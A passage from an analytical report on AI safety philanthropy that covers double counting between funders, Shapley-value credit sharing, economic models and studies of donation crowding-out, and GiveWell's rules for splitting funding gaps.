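If Moskovitz's gifts and BlueDot's awards are separate from Coefficient's figure, the overlap is about $4.8M and the total falls by 0.3%. At the top of the range, the overlap is $51.5M and the total falls by 2.8%, to about $1.80 billion. Habryka's list of pledges for the Lightcone round came to about $24M in July, and $45M is now expected, so Moskovitz's share may have grown. If the whole increase came from him and Coefficient counts it too, the overlap would rise to about 4% of the total.

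Nobody outside Longview and Astralis can tell how much their rows overlap. Some donors to Astralis's pooled fund could be Longview's clients, in which case both organisations may count the same gifts. But even if Longview's figure included every dollar Astralis expects to mobilise, removing the overlap would lower the total by only another 5%.

Double counting therefore makes little difference to the field's total, as Manifund expects, but it matters much more for the small funds. About 35% of Manifund's expected total comes from AISTOF, and at least half of the LTFF's row is counted again under Lightcone Commons. SFF is larger, but up to 45% of its figure could also be in Coefficient's total. Anyone using these rows to estimate the small-grant money outside the largest funders could be far off.

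The estimates in the table's rows add more error to the total for the field than the transfers do. Manifund estimates the OpenAI Foundation's figure at $250M, while the foundation has mentioned $130M or more, and the gap between the two is over twice the largest overlap in the table. Longview's $200M comes from a hiring page it has since taken down. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks, which may include biosecurity, and Macroscopic's $100M covers all its focus areas, including animal welfare.

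Netting also requires a list of individual grants, which some funders don't publish. Trace, Manifund's database of AI safety grants, puts AISTOF's giving for 2026 at $25M instead of $40M. It itemises only 9% of what it records for AISTOF over the years, so an analyst can't check whether the rest went to another listed funder. Adding Britain's Alignment Project to the table would cause a similar problem, because AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences both contribute to its £27M but their shares are not public.

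### Results claimed twice

Funders can double-count results as well as money. Halcyon Futures, which helps people start AI safety organisations, reports $500M in follow-on funding for the organisations and companies it has helped launch. The later funders presumably count that $500M as their own giving and may also claim credit for the results.

Suppose a project needs $1M and can't go ahead with less, and two donors, Alder and Birch, give $500,000 each. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) defines an agent's counterfactual impact as the value of the world with the agent minus the value of the world without it. Without Alder there would be no project, so Alder's impact is the whole project, and the same is true of Birch. Each donor can report that it got a $1M project for $500,000, so together they claim two projects when only one exists.

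Sempere argues for using the Shapley value instead, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation. A donor's Shapley value is how much the donor adds by joining the others, averaged over all the orders in which the donors could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | Alder adds | Birch adds |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, then Birch | 0 | 1 project |
| Birch, then Alder | 1 project | 0 |
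| Average | ½ project | ½ project |

For *n* donors, the Shapley value of donor *i* is

φ(*i*) = (1 / *n*!) × Σ [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is the group that joined before *i*, *v* is the value a group achieves on its own, and the sum runs over all *n*! orders. According to the EA Forum's *Shapley values*, the shares always add up to the total value, and donors who contribute the same amount get the same credit.

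"Contribute" here means to affect the result, so a funder's share of the credit can differ from its share of the money. If Alder gave $900,000 and Birch gave $100,000, and nobody could replace either of them, each would get half the credit.

Measuring credit by counterfactual impact can also give donors too little. Suppose three donors each offer $500,000 to the $1M project. Any two of them would be enough, so the project is still funded if one withdraws, and each donor's counterfactual impact is zero. Yet together the three made the project possible. The Shapley value considers every order in which the donors could join and credits the one who completes the funding, which is always the second. Each donor is second in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

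Users of the Effective Altruism Forum disagree about whether donors should also use Shapley values to choose grants. The post *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls them "indisputably correct" for situations with cooperation. An example from the debate shows why they can help. Suppose a joint project is worth 15 units and needs both Alder and Birch, but each could instead fund a separate project worth 10 units alone. If each expects the other to join, each compares 15 with 10 and chooses the joint project, even though two separate projects would be worth 20 in total. The Shapley value of the joint project is only 7.5 for each donor, so donors comparing Shapley values would both choose the separate projects.

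Critics replied that this advice fails once the other donor has committed. If Birch has already paid for its half and can't get the money back, Alder can add 15 units by completing the joint project or 10 by funding its own. A simple Shapley value calculation still credits Alder with only 7.5 units for the joint project, so a donor following it would fund its own project and add 5 fewer units.

Dividing credit by Shapley value can also lead donors to pay for things that would happen anyway. Suppose Alder can fund either a project worth 3 units that Birch is 99.9% certain to fund otherwise, or a project worth 1 unit that has no other donor. Either donor could pay for the larger project alone, so the Shapley value credits each with 1.5 units, and Alder would choose that project. But Alder's money would make a difference there only in the 0.1% of cases where Birch didn't pay, so its expected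 effect is 0.003 units, compared with 1 unit for the smaller project.

One proposed solution is to treat the decisions of donors who have already committed as fixed, and to calculate Shapley values only for those still deciding. The Shapley value equals the counterfactual value if only one donor is still deciding, or if all the donors decide together and count as a single agent. So the choice between the two measures matters mainly when several independent donors are undecided at the same time.

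Shapley values also depend on which parties are included. If the researchers are as indispensable to the $1M project as the two donors, each of the three parties gets a third of the credit. Each donor's share then falls from a half to a third, even though its gift is the same.

The additionality ratio treats a funding coalition as one agent and compares what happened with what would have happened without it. The Shapley value can then divide the added money among the members. The $30M fund of Alder, Birch and Cedar added $16M to AI safety. If the three members decided independently, Alder's relabelled budget added nothing, Birch added $10M, and Cedar added $6M after accounting for the outside donor's withdrawal. But if Birch joined only because Alder did, neither would have added anything alone. The Shapley value then gives each of them $5M, so Alder gets credit for attracting Birch even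 though its own money was not new.

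## Why one donor's gift can displace another's

In the $30M example, an outside donor gave $4M to a hospital instead of to AI safety after reading that Alder, Birch and Cedar were funding AI safety. Economists have studied this kind of reaction for decades, mostly to find out whether government grants to charities reduce private giving. Their simplest model predicts that donors withdraw almost a dollar for every dollar that someone else adds. Measured displacement ranges from nearly dollar-for-dollar to none, and in some studies a grant increases donations.

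### The standard model

The model treats charity as a public good, something that benefits everyone who cares about it, no matter who pays. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, assumed that people divide their income between private spending and gifts to a single public good. They care how much the good receives in total but not how much of that they gave themselves, and they treat everyone else's gifts as fixed.

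Suppose Birch has *w* dollars to divide between AI safety and private spending, and other donors give *T* to AI safety. Birch puts a weight of *a* on private spending and 1 − *a* on AI safety. Each further dollar matters less to Birch the more money a purpose already has, and a logarithm has this property. If Birch gives *g*, its satisfaction is

*a* × ln(*w* − *g*) + (1 − *a*) × ln(*g* + *T*)

Birch does best when its last dollar would be worth equally much in either use:

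*a* / (*w* − *g*) = (1 − *a*) / (*g* + *T*)

Solving for *g* gives Birch's response to the other donors:

*g* = (1 − *a*)*w* − *aT*

If the result is negative, Birch gives nothing.

With $90M and *a* = 0.8, Birch gives $18M if nobody else gives. If others give $10M, Birch gives $18M − $8M = $10M. The total rises only from $18M to $20M, so the displacement rate is 80 cents per dollar others give. To Birch, the others' $10M is like a windfall, because it pays for work Birch would otherwise have wanted to fund. Birch keeps 80% of it by cutting its own gift.

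If several donors respond to one another in this way, displacement increases. The table shows this for donors who each have $90M and the same preferences as Birch. The last column gives the displacement rate when someone outside the group adds a dollar. For *n* donors, the rate is *na* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*a*), as long as they all keep giving.

| Number of donors | Each gives | Total | Displacement rate |
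|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18.0M | $18.0M | 80 cents |
| 2 | $10.0M | $20.0M | 89 cents |
| 3 | $6.9M | $20.8M | 92 cents |
| 10 | $2.2M | $22.0M | 98 cents |

Ten donors have ten times the wealth of one donor but give only 22% more, because each gives less when the others give. Warr notes that voluntary giving in this model falls short of what would be best for the donors themselves. If Alder and Birch decided together, each would give $18M instead of $10M, and both would prefer the result. A coalition that got them to make a binding agreement to give those amounts would add $16M without making either of them richer or more generous.

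Warr's main result is that moving money between donors who fund the same work doesn't change the total they give to it. If $5M moves from Alder to Birch, Alder's gift falls from $10M to $5M, Birch's rises from $10M to $15M, and the total is still $20M. Each donor changes their gift by exactly the amount they gained or lost, so nobody's private spending changes. Warr proved that this holds even if donors have different tastes. So if Alder hands Birch $5M to regrant, and both already fund the same work, the model predicts no change in the total.

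Government spending is neutral in the same way if the government taxes the donors to pay for it. Suppose it taxes Alder and Birch $4.5M each and gives the $9M to AI safety. Each donor cuts their gift by $4.5M, and the total stays at $20M. But if the $9M comes from outside the group, each cuts their gift by only $4M, and the total rises to $21M. A new foundation resembles the second case because its money doesn't come from the existing donors.

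### Where neutrality fails

Neutrality fails when a donor already gives nothing, because that donor has no gift to cut in response to someone else's. Suppose Elm has the same preferences as Alder and Birch but only $60M. With $20M already going to AI safety, the response formula gives $12M − $16M = −$4M, so Elm gives nothing.

*Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020) shows that donors with identical preferences give nothing if their wealth is below a certain threshold, which is $80M in this example. Moving $5M from Elm to Birch would therefore raise the total, but only to about $20.6M, because Alder would give less once Birch gave more.

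*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986), which Faias and colleagues review, extends Warr's result and distinguishes small transfers from large ones. A small transfer between givers leaves the total unchanged, but a larger one can change who gives, which also changes the total. If $20M moves from Alder to Birch, Alder stops giving and Birch gives $22M, so AI safety receives $2M more than before.

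An outside gift can also be large enough to stop everyone else from giving. Alder and Birch both stop once an outsider gives $22.5M. That gift raises the total by only $2.5M, but each dollar beyond it raises the total by a full dollar. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), a set of lecture notes, has a similar result for government spending, which affects the total only after it has reduced private gifts to zero. A dominant funder's average displacement per dollar can therefore be high even if its next dollar displaces nothing.

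People who don't give can sometimes gain by paying someone who does. Faias and colleagues describe a case with three people, of whom only one gives. If the other two each hand the giver $1, the giver spends part of that $2 on the public good. All three can be better off if the extra spending is worth more than $1 to each of the two who paid. Neither would pay alone, so they need an agreement.

Warr's proof also doesn't extend directly to donors who support several public goods. AI safety donors choose between technical research, policy work, training and other work, and they disagree about which matters most. Moving money from a donor who favours policy to one who favours technical research could change how much each kind of work receives, even if the field's total stayed the same.

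Donors must also know enough about each other to respond. Barbieri and Malueg studied a version of the model in which donors don't know one another's incomes and found that displacement could be one-for-one, smaller or larger. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, the experimenters unexpectedly redistributed income within groups. The groups' total contributions didn't change, as Warr predicted, but individuals adjusted their contributions by less than the model predicts.

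### Warm glow

*Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that the standard model predicts the share of people who give will fall towards zero as the population grows. In reality, many people give to causes that would be almost unaffected by the loss of their gift.

Andreoni (1989), in *Giving with Impure Altruism*, therefore assumed that people also get a "warm glow" from the act of giving. A donor who feels this glow doesn't see someone else's gift as a full substitute for their own, so Andreoni (1990) concludes that one gift will only partly displace another.

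To see how much difference this can make, suppose Birch still puts a weight of 0.8 on private spending but splits the other 0.2 equally between the total for AI safety and its own gift. Its satisfaction is then

0.8 × ln(90 − *g*) + 0.1 × ln(*g* + *T*) + 0.1 × ln(*g*)

with amounts in millions of dollars. Birch still gives $18M if nobody else gives. But if others give $10M, Birch now gives $15M instead of $10M, so the displacement rate falls from 80 cents to 30. And however much others give, Birch never gives less than $10M.

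A foundation can have similar motives. Its founder may want to be the reason a programme exists, or its staff may want grants to show to their board. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), Ali, an economist, adds that people may donate partly to look altruistic. Such motives make a foundation less likely to drop a grant when another donor arrives, and more likely to join a coalition that gives it public credit for grants it had already planned.

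Displacement also depends on the number of donors. *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior* (Ribar and Wilhelm, 2002) describes two opposing effects. If each donor offsets part of an increase in funding, enough donors can together offset all of it. But as donors collectively give more, an addition to the total matters less to each of them, until warm glow is the only reason left to give and donors stop reacting to each other's gifts. With a very large number of donors, displacement therefore tends to be either complete or zero, and the paper finds that it tends to zero for many of the preferences economists usually assume. Among a few donors, displacement is normally partial.

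### How a gift can attract others

In the models so far, a project can use any amount of money. But many projects need a minimum amount to start, so one gift can make another worthwhile. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni 2019) explains that if no single donor can cover a project's fixed costs, everyone may give nothing because they expect the others to do the same. Fundraisers for new buildings avoid this by collecting about 30% of the money from a few large donors before they announce the campaign.

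Suppose a new laboratory needs $4M, and Birch will contribute up to $2.5M, but only if the laboratory opens. If Alder first gives $1.5M, Birch can cover the rest, so Alder's gift brings in $2.5M. If Alder instead gives $3M, Birch has to add only $1M. Alder's gift as a whole still attracts money, but its last $1.5M displaces $1.5M from Birch, so the displacement rate can change sign within a single grant.

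A lead donor who knows more about a project than other donors can also signal to them that it is good by giving a lot. Andreoni argues that a government grant can have the same effect. The strength of the signal depends on how selective the grantmaker is, because other donors learn little from a grant that almost every applicant receives.

### Foundations with fixed budgets

Birch's private spending in the model reasonably describes a wealthy individual who hasn't decided how much to give away. Many foundations instead set a yearly budget before choosing grants, so if someone else pays for a project, they spend the freed money on their next-best grant.

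The same response formula can describe this case if *w* is the foundation's budget and *a* is the weight it puts on all its grants except those to one project. Suppose Alder has an AI safety budget of $200M and gives one think tank a weight of 5%. Alder would give it $10M if nobody else did. If other donors give it $4M, Alder gives $6.2M, and the think tank has $10.2M. Alder has withdrawn 95 cents for each dollar the others added, but that $3.8M goes to other AI safety grants, so the field loses nothing.

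The value of a gift then depends partly on those other grants. The calculation for GiveWell's malaria programmes in Sokoto and Togo set the programme's own value at 1. To compare different projects, let *v* be the project's own value and *u* the value of what the other funder supports instead, with *p* still the chance that the other funder would have paid. The expected value of the gift is

(1 − *p*)*v* + *pu*

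Suppose a laboratory needs $1M for a set of safety tests that Birch values at 10 units. Birch sees a 60% chance that Elm would pay otherwise, and values Elm's next-best grant at 7 units. The gift is then worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2 units

If Elm's next-best grant were worth only 2 units, Birch's gift would be worth 5.2. Suppose Birch could instead spend the $1M on a project worth 6 units that nobody else would fund. Birch should pay for the tests in the first case and the other project in the second, even though Elm is equally likely in both cases to fund the tests if Birch doesn't.

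Birch has to estimate *u* by its own standards, because it may not like Elm's next-best grant as much as Elm presumably does. If Birch thinks Elm's money would go to something harmful instead, *u* is negative, and displacing that money is worse than wasting Birch's own gift. If Birch values Elm's next grant more highly than the tests, it gains by freeing money that Elm would have spent on them.

Elm's freed money may also displace another donor's. Suppose there is a 50% probability that Cedar would have made Elm's next-best grant, and Cedar's own alternative is worth 4 units. Then *u* is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.5 units instead of 7, and Birch's gift is worth 7.3 units. Delay also lowers *u*. If Elm has too few staff to find another grant, as Muehlhauser says of Coefficient Giving, the freed money may go unspent for a year.

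The formula also works if Elm would only reduce its grant, but *p* is then the displacement rate as a fraction of a dollar, so 40 cents becomes 0.4. The formula doesn't cover gifts that attract new money, so an analyst has to add the value of that money separately. GiveWell at first counted all of a programme's costs equally, no matter who paid them. In late 2017 it began to estimate leverage and funging for every charity it recommended. The change raised its cost-effectiveness estimate for one deworming charity, whose programmes attract government money, to about 1.2 times the previous figure.

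### Measurements from other fields

Most measurements of displacement concern government grants to charities. They are hard to interpret because the same event can increase both government and private giving. After a hurricane, the Red Cross receives more from both, which makes it look as if grants attract donations. Andreoni describes an early study in which Abigail Payne corrected for this. She used total government transfers to individuals in each US state to predict the grants that charities received, because those transfers don't depend on how popular each charity is. With this correction, her estimate rose from about zero to about 50%.

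Charities, as well as other donors, may respond to a grant. *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2003) examines whether charities try less hard to raise money when they receive grants, using 14 years of data on 233 arts organisations and 534 social service organisations in the United States. A $1,000 increase in grants reduced fundraising spending by $265 at the arts organisations and by $54 at the social service organisations.

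Their later study, Andreoni and Payne's *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (2011), measured how much of the drop in donations comes from this. It used tax returns from 8,062 US charities between 1985 and 2002, mostly in human services, housing and similar fields. In their preferred estimate, a $1,000 grant had these effects:

| Effect of a $1,000 grant | Amount |
|---|---|
| Change in donations because donors respond to the grant | +$45 |
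| Change in donations because the charity does less fundraising | −$772 |
| Total change in donations | −$727 |
| Money the charity saves on fundraising | +$137 |
| Charity's net gain, including the grant | +$410 |

Andreoni and Payne estimate that the grant would not have reduced donations if charities had kept up their fundraising. By this estimate, donors gave less only because charities asked less. The charities gave up more than $5 in donations for every dollar they saved on fundraising. Andreoni explains that they cut back anyway because many charities set a target for the year and stop raising money once they reach it, and because watchdog groups give poor ratings to charities that spend a lot on fundraising.

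The exact split is less certain than it appears in the table. When Andreoni and Payne changed which organisations they included, the share of displacement caused by donors themselves rose as high as 30%. They left environmental and youth groups out of the main analysis because including them made the results extreme. They also dropped charities that never reported any fundraising, so the findings apply to charities that had fundraising to cut.

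Andreoni also summarises his and Payne's study of more than 13,000 Canadian charities over more than 15 years. They found that when a charity received a government grant, its donations fell by close to the full amount of the grant, and that reduced fundraising explained 64% of the fall. Individuals who gave directly increased their gifts. The loss came from events such as gala dinners, so the charities probably held fewer events or put less effort into them.

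*Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2013) found a more favourable effect in a British programme that distributes lottery money. The study used data on more than 5,000 applications, made between 2002 and 2005, for grants of over £60,000. A panel scored each application and then chose the winners, and sometimes it picked only one of two charities with similar scores. Comparing such charities comes close to a random experiment, since the winner wasn't clearly better than the loser.

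Winning a grant raised a charity's total income, so the grants didn't fully displace other money. Charities with incomes below £1M a year attracted additional income on top of the grant, and the effect lasted well beyond the year of the award. Applicants had usually asked for money to start a distinct new activity, which fits the idea that a first grant makes later ones easier to get. A grant that only funds existing work may not have this effect.

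Private money can also displace donations. Ribar and Wilhelm tested for both kinds of displacement at 125 American relief and development organisations between 1986 and 1992. They found little sign that donors gave less when an organisation received more public money, or when similar organisations spent more. The second result is closer to the situation of AI safety donors, who can choose between many organisations doing related work.

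Laboratory experiments tend to find much more displacement than field studies. Ribar and Wilhelm think both may be right, because experiments involve small groups and field studies involve many donors. Another reason could be that participants in an experiment usually know what the others are giving, whereas American donors may not learn about a government grant until the charity publishes its tax return. Displacement also occurred on a larger scale in the 1930s, when private relief in the United States declined as public relief for the poor expanded.

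The reviews don't establish a single displacement rate. *Government support and charitable donations*, a meta-analysis by de Wit and Bekkers (2017), concludes that displacement depends on the context, and its results vary strongly with the research design. *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, by de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, compares four theories, based on donors' motives, political institutions, signals of quality and charities' own behaviour. It finds that none explains the spread of estimates well enough.

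Studies of government spending as a whole mostly find little displacement. *Do Government Expenditures Shift Private Philanthropic Donations to Particular Fields of Welfare?* (De Wit, Neumayr and colleagues, 2018) found no link between government spending on a field and private donations to it. An updated review, IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, also reports little evidence that government spending reduces private donations. Individual charities could still lose a large share of their donations, because donors who stop giving to one charity may give to another, leaving total giving unchanged.

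### Applying the results to a few large donors

AI safety depends on a few large funders, who employ specialists and can ask one another about planned grants. This makes them more like the small groups in laboratory experiments than the thousands of donors to an American charity, so the low displacement rates from field studies are a poor guide to how Coefficient Giving would react to a grant from Longview Philanthropy. The laboratory rates don't transfer directly either, because participants usually keep the money they don't contribute. A foundation with a fixed AI safety budget may withdraw from a project just as readily but spend the money elsewhere in the field.

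The fundraising effect probably carries over to AI safety in some form, because it doesn't require donors to know about one another. A research group that receives a large grant may stop applying for others. Its income then grows by less than the grant, but the funders it didn't approach can give their money to someone else. Andreoni and Payne's figure of $727 includes money from individual donors who might otherwise have spent it on themselves, so it probably overstates the loss to a field where most funders have fixed budgets. Their remedy should still work for a single project. A coalition that wants its grants to add to a group's income could require the group to keep raising money from others.

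The British lottery result is most relevant to small, new organisations, which are common in AI safety. A first grant can help such a group survive long enough to apply elsewhere, and other funders may treat it as an endorsement. The endorsement would matter less to a funder with its own experts on the topic. The lottery panel chose between charities of similar apparent quality. AI safety funders try to pick the best, so their grantees' later success may owe more to the grantees' quality than to the grant.

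Small individual donors more closely resemble the people in the field studies. Many won't notice a change in a large funder's plans, at least at first. But Ali warned GiveWell that if a large funder always filled any remaining gap, donors would eventually realise that their gifts made no difference to the charity, though this might take a couple of years. A study that measures their giving soon after a coalition's launch could therefore miss much of the displacement.

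None of these studies measured what a pooled fund adds, and most didn't trace where the withdrawn money went. They can help estimate *p*, but they provide little evidence about *u*.

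## Rules for sharing a funding gap: topping up, splitting and matching

Donors who know one another's interests can each gain by letting someone else pay first. Suppose a laboratory needs $4M, and two donors, Alder and Birch, would each pay all of it if nobody else did. If either learns that the other is about to pay, it can spend its own $4M on its next choice. Each therefore has a reason to keep quiet and wait, and the laboratory may get its money late.

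Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, described this problem in GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014). His ideal solution was for both donors to be honest and each pay half. If donors expect this, they lose much less by revealing their plans.

GiveWell faced a harder case that year, because it and a donor disagreed about the size of the gap. The donor told GiveWell of a plan to give $1M to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3M, while the donor put the maximum at $8.3M. GiveWell also advised Good Ventures and many individuals, so it could steer their money away from SCI in response to the donor's gift.

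If GiveWell counted the $1M towards its target, it would recommend $1M less from everyone else, and SCI would raise $6.3M with or without the gift. If the donor had instead said nothing, waited until SCI reached $6.3M and then given, SCI would have raised $7.3M, so the donor's openness would have cost SCI $1M.

GiveWell set the target at $6.8M, halfway between the two totals, and the donor agreed. The gift then added $500,000 to SCI's funding, with a displacement rate of 50 cents per dollar. GiveWell thought it would be unfair to its other readers to ignore what the donor had told it. But using the information fully would have given donors a reason to hide their plans in future.

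A reader, David Barry, suggested weighting the two totals by the money each side controlled. GiveWell was trying to move $3.3M to SCI and the donor had $1M, so the target would be

(3.3 × $6.3M + 1 × $7.3M) / 4.3 ≈ $6.53M

The donor would then add about $230,000 instead of $500,000. Barry used $7.3M for the donor's side because that was the most the donor could achieve by waiting. If he had used the donor's stated maximum, a donor could gain by exaggerating. For example, someone who claimed SCI could use $25M would raise the target by $4.35M with a $1M gift.

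Later that month, GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma” – part II* extended the compromise to other donors. If a donor disagreed with a charity's target and said so, GiveWell offered to raise the target by half of that donor's gift. The offer applied to money that people had given GiveWell to regrant. Secrecy still had an advantage, though a smaller one, because a donor who waited could add a full dollar to the charity's funding for each dollar given, instead of 50 cents. One reader replied that the policy made him more likely to wait until the giving season was over.

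### Three rules for a large donor

Two donors can negotiate, but a foundation dealing with thousands of individuals can only choose a rule and let them respond. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three such rules, which it calls funging, matching and splitting.

Suppose a charity has a $10M funding gap, Alder is the large donor, and small donors give $3M in total. Under funging, Alder waits for the small donors to give and then fills the rest of the gap. Under matching, it gives a dollar for each dollar they give. Under splitting, it commits in advance to half the gap, or $5M, however much they give. The table shows what happens if the small donors raise their total to $4M.

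| Rule | Alder's gift | Charity's total | Added by the extra $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funging | falls from $7M to $6M | stays at $10M | $0 |
| Matching | rises from $3M to $4M | rises from $6M to $8M | $2M |
| Splitting | stays at $5M | rises from $8M to $9M | $1M |

Funging always fills the gap, but it gives small donors no reason to support the charity, because their gifts only save Alder money. GiveWell expected that most individuals wouldn't notice this unless someone pointed it out. It still rejected the rule, because it didn't want its recommendations to appeal only to people who misunderstood them.

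Matching gives small donors the strongest reason to give, but it also lets them decide how much Alder spends and on which charities. If they give only $1M, Alder also gives $1M, and most of the gap remains. If they give to a charity that Alder thinks is weaker, Alder still matches their donations to it.

Splitting is neutral only if Alder chooses its share without trying to predict the others' gifts. If Alder sets its share at 70% because it expects small donors to cover 30%, it is in effect topping up the gifts it expects. GiveWell chose 50% for Good Ventures partly to avoid even the appearance of this.

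GiveWell didn't apply the 50% to everything. It wanted Good Ventures to pay in full for the gaps it considered most important, which came to $24.9M. A wider group of gaps also included other good opportunities that suited individual donors. Good Ventures' total was the greater of two amounts:

max(100% of the must-fund gaps, 50% of the wider gaps)

Half of the wider gaps came to about $44.4M, so they totaled about $89M. GiveWell recommended $44.4M because it was more than the $24.9M in must-fund gaps. The must-fund gaps would have set the recommendation only if they had made up more than half of the total.

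GiveWell then filled the gaps in order of priority until the $44.4M ran out, instead of paying half of each one. This fully funded the most important work, but individuals could only contribute to gaps further down the list.

The rule also left work unfunded. GiveWell estimated, in a passage Hoffman quotes, that other donors were likely to give about $15M between the end of 2015 and January 2016. With Good Ventures' $44.4M, that would have left roughly $29M of the $89M gap unfilled. GiveWell accepted such shortfalls because it believed individual giving could grow greatly if individual donors still had a role.

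GiveWell abandoned the approach in 2016. Good Ventures began to budget its giving to GiveWell's top charities according to its total giving and priorities rather than the size of their funding gaps. With such a budget, a small donor's gift doesn't directly change the total Good Ventures gives to the charities, though it could still change how Good Ventures divides the money among them.

### When a gap carries over to the next year

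Splitting leaves part of the gap open, and the charity may still need that money a year later. In 2016 Carl Shulman, who did some consulting for GiveWell, argued on his blog *Reflective Disequilibrium* that this turns splitting back into funging.

Suppose any unfilled part of the charity's $10M gap carries over to the next year, and Alder pays half of the remaining gap each year. In the first year, Alder pays $5M and then Birch gives $1M. The next year's gap is $4M instead of $5M, so Alder pays $2M instead of $2.5M. That reduction equals half of Birch's gift, and Alder's payments in later years are smaller too.

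| Total the charity has received | Without Birch's gift | With Birch's gift | Added by Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| After year 1 | $5.00M | $6.00M | $1.00M |
| After year 2 | $7.50M | $8.00M | $0.50M |
| After year 3 | $8.75M | $9.00M | $0.25M |
| After year 4 | $9.375M | $9.50M | $0.125M |

After three further rounds of splitting, Alder has withdrawn 87.5 cents for each dollar Birch gave.

Gaps rarely carry over in full, since a charity may lose the chance to do something if it has to wait. Suppose a fraction *x* of the unmet need disappears each year. A gift of $1 then saves *x* dollars' worth of work in the first year, and *x*(1 − *x*)/2 in the second, because some of the remaining need has disappeared and Alder has paid for half of the rest. The sum of this series is

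2*x* / (1 + *x*)

If 10% of the need disappears each year, a $100 gift has a lasting effect of only $18. The effect rises to $40 if 25% disappears each year, and to about $67 if 50% does. Birch therefore adds most by funding work that can't wait. Under this rule, a gift that lets an AI safety group answer a government consultation before the deadline would probably add more than a gift to its reserves.

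The charity may also know when each need will expire. Shulman considers a charity with $100M of new needs a year, each lasting about a year. If the charity spends on the oldest needs first, Alder's gifts rise from $50M in the first year to $75M in the second, and then approach $100M. Alder always pays only half the current gap but ends up funding almost everything, and a small donor adds very little.

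Shulman suggests that the large donor could pay half of each year's new needs and ignore the old ones. Alternatively, it could estimate how much of each small gift it will later offset, and match gifts by enough to compensate. Both remedies give the large donor less control over which needs go unmet.

A reader pointed out that an early gift could have the opposite effect. If a very young organisation receives more money in its first year, it may grow faster and have a larger gap in its second. Alder's half would then be larger too, so the early gift would attract money instead of displacing it. Shulman agreed this could happen. The effect could matter for AI safety groups, since many are young and growing quickly, but only if growth also gives them good uses for more money.

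GiveWell anticipated part of the problem in 2014, when it wrote that a gift to a charity could lead Good Ventures to give less the following year. It called the link indirect and rough, because circumstances change and Good Ventures usually gives round numbers. That seems a fair reply for a small gift in a single year, but it is weaker for a large gap that GiveWell recalculates every year, because the offsets then add up even if nobody intends them.

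### What a fair share would be

Hoffman objects to GiveWell's reason for splitting. GiveWell worried that if Good Ventures filled every gap, other donors would leave and spend their money on causes Good Ventures valued less. Good Ventures would then lose its bargaining power and have less money for work only it wanted to fund. Hoffman compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to exploit the other. He thinks Good Ventures should start by cooperating, which would mean filling the gaps, trusting other donors to use their freed money well, and surveying them to check whether they did.

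Karnofsky had already raised a different worry about filling every gap, in a comment that Hoffman quotes. If Good Ventures always filled the remaining gaps, a donation to a malaria charity would free Good Ventures' money for its other grants. The donor would then be supporting Good Ventures' whole portfolio, including grants that many donors disliked. Hoffman's survey could show whether donors left, but it would need to run for several years because donors may be slow to react, as the economist Nageeb Ali warned.

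Hoffman's *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* adds that partial funding can mislead people, who may see a half-filled gap and assume that Good Ventures can't afford the rest. Hoffman suggested offering refunds to donors who felt misled. But GiveWell had said in a public post that Good Ventures could give anything from nothing to more than $100M, and had explained why it recommended less. Donors who read that post knew the gap was partly a choice, but many probably never read it.

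Even if splitting is right, the size of each funder's share is open to dispute. Hoffman estimates that Good Ventures could give about $500M a year, which is 5% of roughly $10 billion. Other donors gave about $40M on GiveWell's advice in 2015. If everyone paid in proportion to these amounts, Good Ventures' share would be 500/540, or about 93%, instead of 50%.

This comparison probably overstates Good Ventures' share, because the $500M is what it could give to all causes, while the $40M is only what other donors gave to charities that GiveWell recommended. If those donors gave another $200M elsewhere, Good Ventures' share of the combined capacity would be about 68%. Hoffman himself suggests surveying donors about their total charity budgets.

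A share based on budgets also has to change when budgets do. According to Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving accounted for about 72% of the listed funders' AI safety money in 2025 and will account for about 54% in 2026, though Coefficient's 2026 figure may include biosecurity. If an agreement fixed Coefficient's share at the 2025 level, Coefficient would soon have to contribute much more than its proportion of the field's money.

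In a 2016 conversation, whose notes GiveWell published, Ali and Karnofsky discussed a mixture of splitting and funging. Good Ventures would first pay half of each gap, wait to see what individuals gave, and then pay half of whatever remained. With a $10M gap and $3M from small donors, Alder would give $5M and then another $1M, bringing the total from all donors to $9M. If small donors gave $4M instead, Alder's second payment would be $500,000 and the total would be $9.5M. An extra dollar from small donors would therefore add 50 cents to the total, compared with a dollar under splitting and nothing under funging.

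They also considered a version in which Good Ventures would make sure that at least 80% of each gap was filled. In the same example, Alder would add whatever the charity needed to reach $8M. A small donor's extra dollar would add nothing to the charity's total until small donors had given $3M between them, and a full dollar after that. Small donors would have to guess whether their combined giving would pass $3M.

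Ali thought plain splitting was defensible, partly because the large donor moves first and gives everyone else a clear target. But he hadn't heard of the idea before he spoke to GiveWell, and he knew of no research on GiveWell's coordination problem. Economists had mostly studied matching, because fundraisers use it often.

The rules so far set the large donor's share in advance. Two donors who can negotiate could instead base their shares on how much each wants the project. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotton-Barratt and Leather apply the Nash bargaining solution, a standard result about how two parties can divide the gains from an agreement. They assume both donors like the same project best but have different second choices.

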